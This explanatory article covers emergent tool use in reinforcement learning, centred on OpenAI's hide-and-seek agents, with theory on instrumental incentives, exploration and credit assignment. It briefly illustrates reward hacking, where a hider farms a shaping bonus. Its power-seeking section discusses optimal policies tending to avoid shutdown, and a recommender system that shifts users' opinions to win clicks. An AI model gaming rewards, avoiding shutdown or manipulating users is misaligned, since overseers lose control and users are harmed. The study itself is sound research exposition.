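# Emergent tool use without explicit reward

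## What it means for a reward to leave objects out

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, and rewarded the hiders only for staying out of the seekers' sight. The hiders learned to drag boxes together, lock them in place and shelter behind them, although no part of the reward concerned boxes. This kind of behaviour, in which an agent learns by trial and error to use an object that its reward leaves out, is usually called emergent tool use.

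An object can be missing from the reward and still enter training some other way, for instance because the designers gave the agent a special action for picking it up. Most of the terms needed to distinguish these cases come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical score instead of from worked examples.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent and an environment interact in small time steps. The state is the situation at a given step, such as where every player and box is. The agent often sees only part of the state. For example, a hider in the OpenAI game observes things in its line of sight within a 135-degree cone in front of it. The agent uses a rule called a policy to choose an action based on what it observes. The policy is now usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action.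 The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number determined by the reward function, a rule that the designers fix in advance.

In hide-and-seek, each hider receives a reward of 1 on every step when all the hiders are out of sight, and -1 when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square receives -10. Each round of the game, called an episode, lasts 240 steps. The first 40% of these steps are the preparation phase, when the seekers cannot move and all rewards are zero.

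Training tries to raise the total over the episode, whatever any single step brings. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines this total, the return, as a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the current reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, an agent that gets a single reward of 1 after 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that gets it after 17 steps has a return of 0.84. Without discounting or the boundary penalty, a hider's return for a whole round lies between -144 and 144, because 144 of the 240 steps carry a reward. A hider that drags a box into place during the preparation phase gets no reward at the time, so any benefit has to come through the rewards in those later steps.

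The agent learns by trial and error. It plays many episodes, varying its actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with better consequences more probable. No one tells the agent which action was right. Returns are noisy, since a hider may survive a round through luck, so many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the return from a given state. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) explains that the policy, or "actor", selects the actions and the critic estimates how good they are.

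For example, suppose the critic predicts a return of 10 from the current state. The agent acts, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a state from which the critic predicts 12. Ignoring discounting, the result is 3 better than predicted (1 + 12 - 10). The algorithm makes that action more likely in the original state and raises the critic's prediction for that state. The critic is trained on the same rewards as the policy and adds no separate objective.

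### One task, three rewards

The simplest way to reward hiders for staying hidden is a task reward, which depends only on whether the agent achieves the task. A hider receives 1 when hidden and -1 when seen. A task reward may come at every step, as it does here, or only once, as when a language model receives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A shaped reward adds terms for intermediate steps. The designers might keep the 1 and -1 and add 0.1 each time a hider pushes a box into a doorway. If the hiders then learn to block doorways, they have learned a trick that the designers already knew and chose to reward. A hider may also learn to push the same box in and out of a doorway to collect the 0.1 repeatedly, which the designers did not want. Researchers call this reward hacking.

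The third option is an exploration bonus, also called intrinsic motivation. An agent that only repeats what has worked so far will never find anything better. As a remedy, Murphy describes adding to the regular reward a bonus that is large when the agent has rarely tried an action in a given state. For the hiders, the bonus might be 1/√n, where n is the number of times the current arrangement of boxes has occurred. The bonus would be 1 for the first occurrence and 0.1 for the hundredth.

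A count-based exploration bonus has no term for hiding or shelters, and what it rewards depends on what the designers choose to count. In its account of the hide-and-seek work, OpenAI describes a comparison that counted only the positions of the boxes on the floor, which rewarded agents only for moving boxes to new places. Counting the agent's own positions would reward moving around. The label "exploration bonus" therefore doesn't show whether objects figure in the incentives, and one has to check what is counted.

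### What counts as a tool

The everyday idea of a tool is looser than it seems. Qin, Brawer and Scassellati (2023) point out in *Robot tool use* that if tool use means using objects to achieve a goal, then a robot that stores food in a refrigerator is using a tool, and so is a robot that supports itself on the floor. Researchers in animal behaviour have argued for decades over what counts as tool use. Beck's widely accepted definition required an unattached object that the animal holds or carries and orients properly. St. Amant and Horton later objected that an animal can use a stick that is still attached to a tree. They instead required a changing mechanical interaction between the tool and its target, or a tool that carries information to its user. On their view, cracking a nut with a rock is tool use, but stacking boxes to reach bananas is not, because the boxes stay put once stacked.

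By that last standard, the best-known example of emergent tool use, a shelter made of locked boxes, would not be tool use either, because the shelter stays put. Qin and colleagues count static arrangements as tool use, but they require the robot to attach the object to its gripper or hand. *Impacted Bones*, a review of evidence for tool use among early human ancestors, notes that the definition may change how one judges a primate's abilities and even where one thinks tool use began.

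Research on trained agents needs a broad definition of a tool. Here, a tool is an object or program that the agent uses to change its chances of succeeding at the task and that is not itself the goal. "Uses" implies actions that the agent could have left out, so the floor is not a tool. A refrigerator still counts as one, which is tolerable. The clause about the goal matters in a variant of hide-and-seek in which Baker and colleagues scattered food pellets and gave hiders extra reward for eating while hidden. The food is part of the goal and therefore not a tool, but the boxes around it can still be tools.

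Some would resist counting programs as tools. A language model can often call a code interpreter, which runs the code the model writes and returns the output. St. Amant and Horton's clause about information gives some support for calling the interpreter a tool. One of the cases behind that clause was a gorilla that tested the depth of a pond with a stick. *Tool mastering today*, which discusses computing tools directly, argues that a classical definition can accommodate some non-mechanical tools, but that stretching it to cover every new kind would make it too broad for science. A broad definition does little harm here, because a box and an interpreter raise the same problem. The reward has no term for either, and the agent may learn to use it anyway.

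Beck held that a tool user should understand how the tool connects to the goal, since otherwise a rat that presses a lever for food in a laboratory cage would count as one. Qin and colleagues keep this requirement for robots. There is no agreed test for such understanding in a neural network, and the definition above omits the requirement, so the rat counts as a tool user. Baker and colleagues make a stronger claim than this definition requires when they write of agents that "intentionally change their environment to suit their needs".

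Emergent tool use is tool use that an agent learns when no reward, bonus or penalty refers to the tool. If a language model already ran code before reinforcement learning began, the code-running did not emerge from that training, though a change in how often or how well the model runs code might have.

### Using an object and relying on it

Footage of an agent handling a box shows that the agent uses the box, but not that the box helps. A hider may push a box around the room to no benefit, and a language model may run a program and then ignore the output. If removing the object lowers performance, the agent relies on it. An agent can also rely on an object it never handles. For example, a hider that has learned to stop behind the nearest box would lose its cover if the box disappeared.

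Taking the boxes away from a trained agent tests whether its policy depends on them, while training a new agent without boxes tests whether the task requires them. The results can differ because the new agent may find another way to hide. A trained agent may also do badly after the removal only because it has never encountered an empty room. Leaving the object in view but making it useless partly avoids this problem, for example by using a box that blocks nobody's view or an interpreter that returns nothing. In competitive games, removing the boxes affects both hiders and seekers, so the change in score reflects how much both teams relied on them.

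### Four places where an object can enter training

Even when an agent clearly relies on an object, we still need to explain how the agent came to use it. There are four places to look for the explanation. The examples in the table are illustrations, except for the hide-and-seek game's interface, which is real.

| Where the object enters | Boxes in hide-and-seek | A code interpreter for a language model |
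|---|---|---|
| The reward | Hiders score only if a box blocks the door | An answer earns credit only if the model ran code to reach it |
| A bonus or penalty | Extra reward for rare box positions | A deduction for each program that fails |
| The interface | A "grab" action; box positions in the observation | A prompt that tells the model it may run code |
| The prior from earlier training | A policy that learned to push boxes in another game | Pretraining on text that contains many programs |

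Checking whether a reward leaves objects out is easy when the reward is a short rule, but harder when it comes from a trained model. Murphy describes MineDojo, a simulator for training agents in the video game Minecraft, where researchers trained a reward model on videos paired with text. The model scores how well the most recent frames match a goal, such as shearing a sheep to obtain wool. If players in the videos usually hold shears when they do this, the score could rise whenever shears are in view, even though nobody wrote a rule about shears.

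In the main hide-and-seek game, the only penalty concerns the agent's own position. But Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a smaller environment, with one room in a corner, where an agent receives a negative reward for leaving the environment or taking an object outside it. The object penalty gives agents no reason to build a shelter, but it does refer to objects, so the boxes in the smaller environment do not meet the strict definition.

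An interface can make tool use much easier to discover even if it gives the agent no reward. Hide-and-seek agents can move, grab and lock, and the last two actions apply only to objects. Grabbing binds the agent to the closest object in reach, so it doesn't have to learn how to grip. The agents also don't have to pick boxes out of a camera image, because they receive each visible object as a separate entry with its position and velocity. During training, the critic also receives information about boxes the agent cannot see. A robot with a camera and a mechanical hand would first have to learn to recognize and grasp objects.

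The prior matters most for language models. Unlike a policy that starts from random weights, which has no learned tendency to use boxes or anything else, a language model has been trained on large amounts of text that describe calculators, search engines and programs together with the problems people solve with them. The prompt may only need to name the tool for the model to try it.

Baker and colleagues state that there are "no explicit incentives" for their agents to interact with objects, and OpenAI adds that there are no direct incentives to explore. They contrast this with earlier work on tool-using agents, whose designers, they say, explicitly rewarded interaction with tools. These statements cover only the reward and any bonus or penalty. A claim of emergent tool use also has to be checked against the interface and the prior.

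Some kinds of evidence allow more of that check than others. A mathematical argument can establish that the best policy for a given reward would use an object, under stated assumptions, but training may never find that policy. One long training run can prove that training sometimes finds it, but not which ingredient was responsible. To identify the ingredient, researchers need ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of the system and train again. Experiments with simulated agents and robots that have no opponent can show whether competition is necessary. Language models trained on correct answers start with a strong prior, so the informative comparison is between the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Observations of released systems can establish that a behaviour occurs in the products people use, but outsiders seldom know enough about the training to exclude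 any of the four routes.

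## Theory: why unmentioned objects gain value, and when learning finds their use

An agent's return depends on both the reward function and how the world responds to the agent's actions, so an object that is absent from the reward function can still affect the return. In hide-and-seek, the reward depends only on whether seekers can see hiders, but hiders can move boxes to block the seekers' view. A hider that blocks a doorway with a box may therefore collect more reward later in the round.

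The box then has instrumental value, meaning that it raises later reward. But agents may never discover an object's instrumental value, so a theory of emergent tool use has to explain both when a task makes an object worth using and when trial and error will find the use.

### When a task makes an object worth using

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse incentives by drawing causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram has a node for the agent's decision, a node for the utility (here, the return), and nodes for other things that matter. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. The analysis covers a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. One chain of arrows for hide-and-seek would be:

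choice of policy → positions of boxes → what seekers can see → return

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can gain utility by influencing that variable. They prove that a diagram admits such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. The positions of the boxes lie on such a path. The positions of fixed walls do not, because hiders cannot move them, even if doing so would be useful. Scuff marks on the floor do not either, even if every successful hider leaves them, because they have no influence on what seekers see.

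Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts to a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks. The opinions therefore admit an instrumental control incentive, although the objective has no term for them. The system might get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions, since an emotional user may be easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would no longer affect the reward.

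Under the theorem, there is no incentive without a path, whatever the numbers are. A path means only that some set of numbers would create an incentive, and the actual numbers may not. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram also doesn't show how strong one incentive is compared with another.

Even when boxes can affect the hiders' return, the gain from using them varies, as an invented example shows. Suppose hiders score 1 or -1 on each of 144 steps, as in the OpenAI game. If they are hidden for a fraction h of those steps, their undiscounted return is 144 × (2h − 1). Hiders who are hidden half the time get 0. If a fort keeps them hidden 95% of the time, they get 129.6, so the fort is worth 129.6. If seekers use ramps to climb in and cut the 95% to 60%, the hiders get 28.8. If the hiders already stay hidden 95% of the time without a fort, perhaps because the room has many corners,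 building one gains nothing.

The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive makes the same kind of comparison:

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

U is the utility under an optimal policy, X is the variable, and X_d is the value X would have had under some other decision d. Everything else stays as it was under the optimal policy. The incentive exists if the two sides differ for every optimal policy. In the example, X is whether a fort stands and d is the decision not to build. Removing only the fort lowers expected utility from 129.6 to 0 in the room where forts help, but leaves it at 129.6 in the room full of corners.

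This definition concerns the best policies for a task, not a particular agent's reasoning. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes such incentives from intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy. An incentive analysis can support the claim that hiders would gain from moving boxes, but not the claim by Baker and colleagues that their agents change the environment "intentionally".

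### How an opponent changes an object's value

In the fort example, ramps lowered the fort's value from 129.6 to 28.8. Only the seekers' policy had changed, while the hiders' reward, boxes and abilities stayed the same. The table extends the example to seekers with different skills, again with invented percentages.

| What the seekers have learned | Hidden without a fort | Hidden with a fort | Hiders' gain from the fort |
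|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (they wander about) | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| To chase hiders | 50% | 95% | 129.6 |
| To chase hiders and climb ramps | 50% | 60% | 28.8 |

The reward function stays the same throughout, but the value of an object changes as the other team learns. Hiders gain nothing from a fort while the seekers wander about, but they gain a lot once the seekers learn to chase. Forts then make ramps worth using. A ramp gains the seekers nothing while the hiders stay in the open, but 100.8 when the hiders are in a fort (129.6 − 28.8). The hiders then have a reason to lock the ramps away.

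*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) calls a sequence like this an autocurriculum. A curriculum in machine learning is a series of tasks that researchers arrange to help a system learn, but in an autocurriculum the learners create the series for each other by adapting. Each new task is a "challenge", which the paper defines as a change in the value of a policy relative to other policies. For example, staying in the open is as good as building a fort until the seekers in the table learn to chase, and then it is much worse.

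They illustrate the opponent's role with a one-player game in which the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

An opponent also affects what an agent experiences. Researchers usually describe a trade-off between exploiting the best known behaviour and exploring others. Leibo and colleagues describe "exploration by exploitation", in which an agent keeps following its current best policy but meets new situations because its surroundings have changed. For example, when a seeker drops into a hider's fort, the hider finds out what happens without needing an exploration bonus.

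An autocurriculum can also repeat old challenges. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy loses to another, so players who keep adapting may face the same challenges forever. Forgetting can have a similar effect. If hiders gave up on forts and seekers therefore stopped practising with ramps, forts would become useful again and the cycle could restart. Leibo and colleagues note that successful self-play algorithms generally train agents against a large and varied set of older policies as well as the latest one.

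A fort can have value even without an opponent. If a fixed camera swept the room and hiders lost points whenever they were in its view, a fort would help in the same way. But the camera would never learn to use a ramp, so the hiders would have no reason to learn to lock ramps away. Competition can keep changing which objects are worth using, so there is reason to expect it to produce longer sequences of tool use.

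### Would objects help with almost any reward?

Some researchers have argued that certain things, such as money or staying alive, are useful for almost any goal. If this also holds for movable objects, we should expect tool use under a wide range of rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known mathematical results of this kind. The results are for finite Markov decision processes, models in which the agent sees the full state and the numbers of states and actions are finite.

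They define the power of a state as the best return an agent could get from there, averaged over a range of reward functions. They leave out the reward for the current state and rescale the result. Having more options gives a state more power because the best option is then better on average. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay or move to a second state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

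Turner and colleagues then compare two actions, where the futures available after the first include a copy of those available after the second, with the states relabelled. They prove that, under certain conditions on which states the agent can reach, the first action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the second. They also prove that policies that maximize long-run average reward tend to avoid ending up in any particular state when others are available. Shutdown is often a single state with no exit, so such policies tend to avoid it.

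"Most reward functions" has a special meaning here, which Turner and Tadepalli (2022) illustrate with Pac-Man in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose Pac-Man can die immediately, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible orders, death is worth the most in two, and a fruit, which Pac-Man must stay alive to reach, is worth the most in the other four. The theorems generalize this count by taking any assignment of rewards to states and considering all the ways of shuffling those rewards among the states.

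This is hard to apply to boxes that the reward doesn't mention. An agent that can move boxes can bring about more states than one that can't, but shuffling rewards among states can make the reward depend on where the boxes are. Suppose the state consists of whether a hider is hidden or seen and whether a box is on the left or the right. The reward is 1 in the two hidden states and 0 in the two seen states. There are six ways to place the two 1s among the four states, and four of them make the reward depend on the box's position. If the box has ten possible positions, only two of the 184,756 ways to place ten 1s among the twenty states ignore the box.

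In this example, nearly all of the reward functions in "most reward functions" refer to the box directly. We can therefore infer very little from a majority of them about rewards that leave the box out, which are the ones that matter for emergent tool use.

Having more options also doesn't always mean getting a higher score. A hider in a sealed fort can reach fewer places in the next few steps than a hider in the open, but may be much better at staying hidden. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that in many situations, no relevant notion of power ranks the agent's options, so knowing that an agent tends to seek power doesn't help predict what it will do.

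Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises further objections. He is responding to the argument that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, but some of his points also apply to tools. He distinguishes what would help an agent achieve a goal from what the agent will pursue. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other things. He also argues that facts about shuffled rewards are weak evidence about a given agent, because the agent acts on the values it actually has.

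Thorstad also objects that the count of states depends on how one describes the world. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal, even if the agent only counts sheep there. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them similarly, but then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do. The same problem arises for boxes, since recording their positions to the millimetre instead of the metre creates many more states without making the boxes more useful.

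Turner and colleagues say their results apply only to optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, although they expect the main conclusions to generalize. Most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent, and training rarely finds an optimal policy for a complex task.

Later work narrows this gap. Turner and Tadepalli show that the decision procedure need only be "retargetable", not optimal, roughly meaning that changing its inputs, such as the rewards, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger set. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers a trained agent that faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. Under some assumptions, one can swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of another state without changing any reward the agent received in training. The training rewards therefore don't determine which choice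 the agent will make. But this result concerns behaviour after training and leaves open whether an agent will learn to use a particular object during training.

The theorems make it plausible that flexible control over the world is often useful. They don't establish that boxes are useful in hide-and-seek. Showing that requires a calculation like the one in the fort example.

### Trying the tool often enough

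Turner and Tadepalli use the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* to show how an incentive can exist without affecting what an agent learns. The player gets points for collecting items and opening doors, and many of the items are outside the first room. DQN, a learning algorithm, explores too poorly to train a policy that leaves that room. The agent never receives the rewards in other rooms, so they don't affect its policy, whether a sword there is worth 5 points or 5,000.

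A simple model shows what happens when an agent does try a tool, but rarely. Suppose that at the start of each attempt at a task, the agent uses a tool with probability p and otherwise goes without. One adjustable number, θ, controls this choice through the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability:

p = sigmoid(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Let q_tool be the expected reward of an attempt with the tool and q_no_tool the expected reward of an attempt without it. The agent's overall expected reward is

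J = p × q_tool + (1 − p) × q_no_tool

Training changes θ in the direction that raises J, by an amount proportional to the slope of J. The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so if the two expected rewards stay fixed,

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(q_tool − q_no_tool)

In practice, the algorithm has to estimate this slope from samples. Baker and colleagues give a typical estimator, which multiplies each action's advantage by the slope of the logarithm of the action's probability and averages over actions. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the policy's average.

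The estimator gives the same result in this model. If Δ is the gap q_tool − q_no_tool, an attempt with the tool has an advantage of (1 − p)Δ, and the slope of log p is 1 − p. An attempt without the tool has an advantage of −pΔ, and the slope of log(1 − p) is −p. Multiplying each advantage by its slope and weighting by how often each choice occurs gives p(1 − p)²Δ + (1 − p)p²Δ, which simplifies to p(1 − p)Δ.

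The formula has no term that rewards tool use itself, so tool use becomes more likely only if it leads to more reward. The slope also depends on how often the agent already uses the tool. Suppose a language model answers 70% of questions correctly with a code interpreter and 50% without, so that the tool raises the expected reward by 0.2. The slope is then 0.048 at p = 0.4 and only 0.002 at p = 0.01. If each update adds exactly the slope to θ, reaching p = 0.5 takes 9 updates from p = 0.4 but more than 500 from p = 0.01.

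Early attempts to use a tool may also fail often. Suppose the model still answers 50% of questions correctly without the interpreter, but 70% when its program works and only 40% when the program fails, because the error confuses it. If a share k of its programs work, the gap is 0.3k − 0.1, which is positive only if more than a third of the programs work. At k = 0.2, the gap is −0.04, and training reduces tool use. The model then gets less practice at writing programs, so it may stop using the interpreter before it writes them well enough to benefit.

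Many algorithms counteract this with an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the probabilities of different actions spread out. Baker and colleagues list an entropy coefficient of 0.01. With that coefficient and a gap of −0.04 in the model above, the probability of using the tool would settle at about 1.8% instead of falling towards zero. The agent would still get some practice, and tool use could recover if the attempts improved. The bonus isn't specific to any tool, but it can help keep the agent using one long enough to learn how.

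The calculation so far assumes that training uses the exact slope. With a limited number of samples, a rare action may not appear. Training for language models often compares a group of attempts at the same question. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one uses the tool is 1 − (1 − p)^16. This is 99.97% at p = 0.4 but 15% at p = 0.01. In the other 85% of groups, the algorithm has no attempt with the tool to compare with the rest.

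Even when one of the 16 attempts uses the tool, that attempt may fail for an unrelated reason. Attempts with the tool succeed 70% of the time when the programs work, so only about 11% of groups at p = 0.01 contain a successful one. Pooling many questions helps, because a thousand groups would contain about 160 attempts with the tool on average. A larger batch makes the estimate of the slope less noisy without increasing the expected slope, so batch size is worth varying in experiments.

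Building a fort is harder to discover than calling an interpreter because it takes many actions. Baker and colleagues describe tool use as a difficult exploration problem because only a very specific set of actions leads to more reward. If a fort took five actions and an untrained hider had a 10% chance of getting each one right, it would build one in one round out of 100,000. Discovery is much easier if part of the sequence already brings reward. For example, a single box might block a seeker's view for a few steps. The hider could learn to use one box first, and adding a second would then be only a small change.

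The interface and the prior can therefore determine whether an agent learns to use a tool. The "grab" action makes a successful first attempt more likely, and pretraining may give a language model a high p and let it write programs that mostly work.

### Crediting the tool for a later reward

An agent may try a tool often and still not learn to use it if the training algorithm can't connect the attempt with a reward that comes much later. In the OpenAI game, a hider that locks a box on the first step receives no reward until the preparation phase ends 96 steps later.

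With a discount factor γ of 0.998, which Baker and colleagues use, a reward 96 steps away keeps 83% of its value, compared with 38% at γ = 0.99. The fort in the earlier example was worth 129.6 without discounting. Discounted to the first step of the round, it is worth about 93 with γ = 0.998 and about 26 with γ = 0.99. A small change in the discount factor can therefore remove most of the incentive to prepare.

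Discounting sets how much a delayed reward is worth, but the algorithm still has to work out which action earned it. Baker and colleagues use a method called generalized advantage estimation, which estimates how much better an action was than expected. It starts with the gap between what the critic predicted and what happened at each step, here called the surprise:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

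Here r_t is the reward at step t, and V(s) is the critic's prediction for state s. The advantage of an action at step t is a weighted sum of the surprises from then on:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later surprises count in the sum. Baker and colleagues set it to 0.95, so the weight on later surprises is multiplied by 0.998 × 0.95 = 0.948 at each step. The weight halves about every 13 steps and falls to about 0.6% after 96 steps.

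They also cut play into windows of 160 steps, and the sum stops at the end of the window. A window that begins at the start of a round covers only the first 64 of the 144 scored steps. If the critic has learned nothing yet and always predicts 0, an action on the first step that leads to the fort would get an estimated advantage of only about 0.1, although the fort is worth about 93. Random variation in the rest of the round could easily drown out this signal.

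The rest of the credit has to pass through the critic. Over many rounds, the critic can learn that hiders in a sealed room tend to get high returns. Suppose it predicts 90 when the room is sealed and 0 when it is open. When a hider locks the last box in place, the reward for that step is still 0, but the prediction jumps from 0 to 90. The surprise is 0.998 × 90 − 0, or about 90, and it counts with full weight. The hider therefore gets credit as soon as it locks the box, long before any seeker moves.

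The critic can learn this gradually. It first learns to predict returns in states shortly before the reward, then in states that lead to those, and so on back to the preparation phase. But it must distinguish a sealed room from an open one. If its input doesn't include the boxes' positions, its prediction can't change correctly when a hider locks one. Giving the critic information that the hiders lack may therefore help them learn to use tools without changing their reward.

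Setting λ to 1 would reduce this dependence on the critic, because the direct weight after 96 steps would be 83% instead of 0.6%. But it would also add noise, because each action would get credit or blame for nearly everything that happened afterwards, including the other players' lucky and unlucky moves. A lower λ reduces this noise but relies more on the critic, which may be wrong.

Language models can have a similar problem when the only reward is for the final answer. If the algorithm applies the same score to every part of an attempt, it discourages a useful program when the attempt ends with a careless mistake, and encourages a useless one when the attempt succeeds anyway. These errors can average out over enough attempts, but this takes longer when the model rarely uses the tool.

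### Predictions that experiments can test

On this account, an agent learns to use a tool if using it raises the agent's reward, the agent tries it often enough, and the training algorithm credits the tool's use for the improvement. Researchers can change each of these conditions separately.

Researchers can test whether the reward drives tool use by making the tool useless or making the task easy without it. For example, they could replace the boxes with ones that seekers can see through. Agents trained with these boxes should not learn to build forts, and agents that already build them should gradually stop if training continues. A stronger opponent should increase tool use if the tool helps against that opponent, and decrease it if the opponent has found a way around the tool.

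If the difficulty is that agents rarely try the tool, anything that makes useful attempts more common should help, even with the same reward. Researchers could show the agent examples, simplify the controls, or start some rounds with a nearly finished fort. A larger batch should also help when rare attempts make the estimates noisy. If the difficulty is credit assignment, a shorter preparation phase or a better-informed critic should help, even if untrained agents handle the boxes only as often as before.

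When an agent never uses a tool, any of these obstacles could be responsible. One test is to teach the agent to use the tool and then continue training with the original task reward. If the agent keeps using the tool and scores better with it, the original reward favored tool use, but the original training failed to discover it. If tool use steadily declines even though the agent is skilled and the algorithm assigns credit well, the tool was probably not worth using for that reward.

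## The hide-and-seek training run

Baker and colleagues' agents learned to build forts after about 25 million rounds, although forts are hard to discover by trial and error. With more training, the agents learned four more ways to use or disable boxes and ramps, and the last two surprised the researchers.

### The arena and the agents

The game runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that computes how solid objects move and collide. Each round has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of which are elongated. The rooms, the fixed walls, and the starting positions of agents and objects vary at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing where to put a particular box.

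The seekers stay frozen for the first 96 of the 240 steps, and scoring starts after that. The whole team of hiders is penalized if any one of them is seen, so a hider gains from sheltering its teammates as well as itself.

The agents are spheres that can move (by a push or a turn), grab objects and lock them, and they can combine these actions on each step. A grabbed object stays attached while the agent keeps the grab action on, so an agent drags a box by grabbing it and moving. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so seekers cannot move a box that hiders have locked.

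Each agent receives the separate entries for the objects and agents in view, along with readings from 30 sensors that measure distances all around it. It also receives every agent's team and the time left in the preparation phase.

The default model has 1.6 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The network first turns each entry into a list of numbers, using the same learned conversion for all boxes and another for all ramps, so what it learns about one box applies to the others. An attention mechanism then relates the entries to each other, and the network averages the results, so it can handle any number of objects in any order. A memory component can carry information from earlier steps.

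Hiders and seekers all run copies of the same network, and each copy acts only on what its own agent observes. The agents train by self-play, so whenever the network gets better at seeking, the hiders face better opponents. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own network instead, the agents went through the same six stages but needed more rounds.

The training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that makes actions with a positive advantage more likely while limiting how far each update can go. Averaged over many actions, it maximizes

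min(ℓA, clip(ℓ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

Here A is the action's estimated advantage, ℓ is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and "clip" keeps ℓ between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the old policy locked a box with 10% probability, and the round then went better than expected. The expression grows until the new probability reaches 12%, then stops growing. It therefore takes repeated success, rather than a few lucky rounds, to make a rare action common. Each adjustment to the policy also averages over 64,000 fragments of play, each ten steps long.

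### Six stages

At first the agents move about aimlessly. The seekers then learn to chase and the hiders to run away. A hider may duck behind a wall or a box, but it doesn't yet rearrange anything. Running is a poor defence against a competent seeker because the reward depends on whether hiders are seen, and a hider in the open is visible however fast it moves.

After about 25 million rounds, the hiders learn to build forts. During the preparation phase, they push boxes together or against walls, lock them and stay inside. The hiders often fetch a box each. In one round that Baker and colleagues illustrate, the hiders enclose themselves with three boxes, and the seekers can't get in for the rest of the round. Chasing no longer helps the seekers, who lose a point on every step unless they can get past the boxes.

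The seekers take another 75 million rounds to learn to drag a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump in. The earlier point about partial success plausibly explains the long delay, since a seeker gains nothing by moving a ramp halfway to the fort. However, the record of the run doesn't isolate the cause.

Forts are now much less safe, and within about 10 million rounds the hiders respond by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area, locking them there and building the fort far away. This stage may have come so quickly because the hiders already knew how to drag and lock boxes and mainly had to apply those skills to ramps.

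The researchers thought the sequence would end here, because the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, none of the first four stages had surprised them. But after about 380 million rounds in total, the seekers learned what OpenAI calls box surfing. Seekers can't move a locked ramp, but they can still climb it. A seeker drags a box next to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box and rides it to the fort.

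Any box the hiders leave unlocked is now a danger to them, so in the sixth stage they learn to lock all the spare boxes before building their fort. Quanta Magazine reports that this happened at 458 million rounds, or about 110 billion steps of play.

Baker and colleagues give two figures for how long ramp defence took. The intervals above add up to 110 million rounds, but elsewhere they report that the default setup needed 132.3 million rounds, or 31.7 billion steps, over 34 hours. They don't explain the difference. The first figure may mark when the behaviour began to appear and the second when it met some fixed criterion, or the first may be rounded more heavily.

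The second figure works out to about 3.9 million rounds per hour, which would make 467 million in five days. This agrees well with *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, in which lead researcher Bowen Baker told Benson that the agents played for five days, with about 4,000 games running in parallel.

### How the researchers tracked object use

In a competitive game, the reward curve may not show what the agents are learning. Suppose the hiders stay out of sight 60% of the time both before and after 50 million rounds of training. Both teams may have learned nothing, or the hiders may have learned to lock ramps while the seekers learned to surf on boxes. The seekers' curve adds no information, because their reward is the negative of the hiders' reward.

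Rating systems such as Elo, which comes from chess, can show whether a policy beats its predecessors, but not whether it wins by using a new strategy or by playing an old one better.

Baker and colleagues therefore measured what happened to the objects. They recorded the largest distance that any box or ramp moved, both in the preparation phase and over the game. They also counted how many objects of each type were locked at the end of the preparation phase and at the end of the round. Four of the stages correspond to changes that they describe:

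| Stage | Rounds of training so far | Change in the object statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Fort building | about 25 million | Hiders move and lock boxes much more during preparation |
| Ramp use | about 100 million | Ramps move more after preparation |
| Box surfing | about 380 million | Boxes move slightly more after preparation |
| Surf defence | about 458 million | Hiders lock more boxes during preparation |

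Splitting the figures by phase helps show which team moved the objects. Seekers can't move during preparation, so only hiders can move objects then. After preparation, either team could have moved them.

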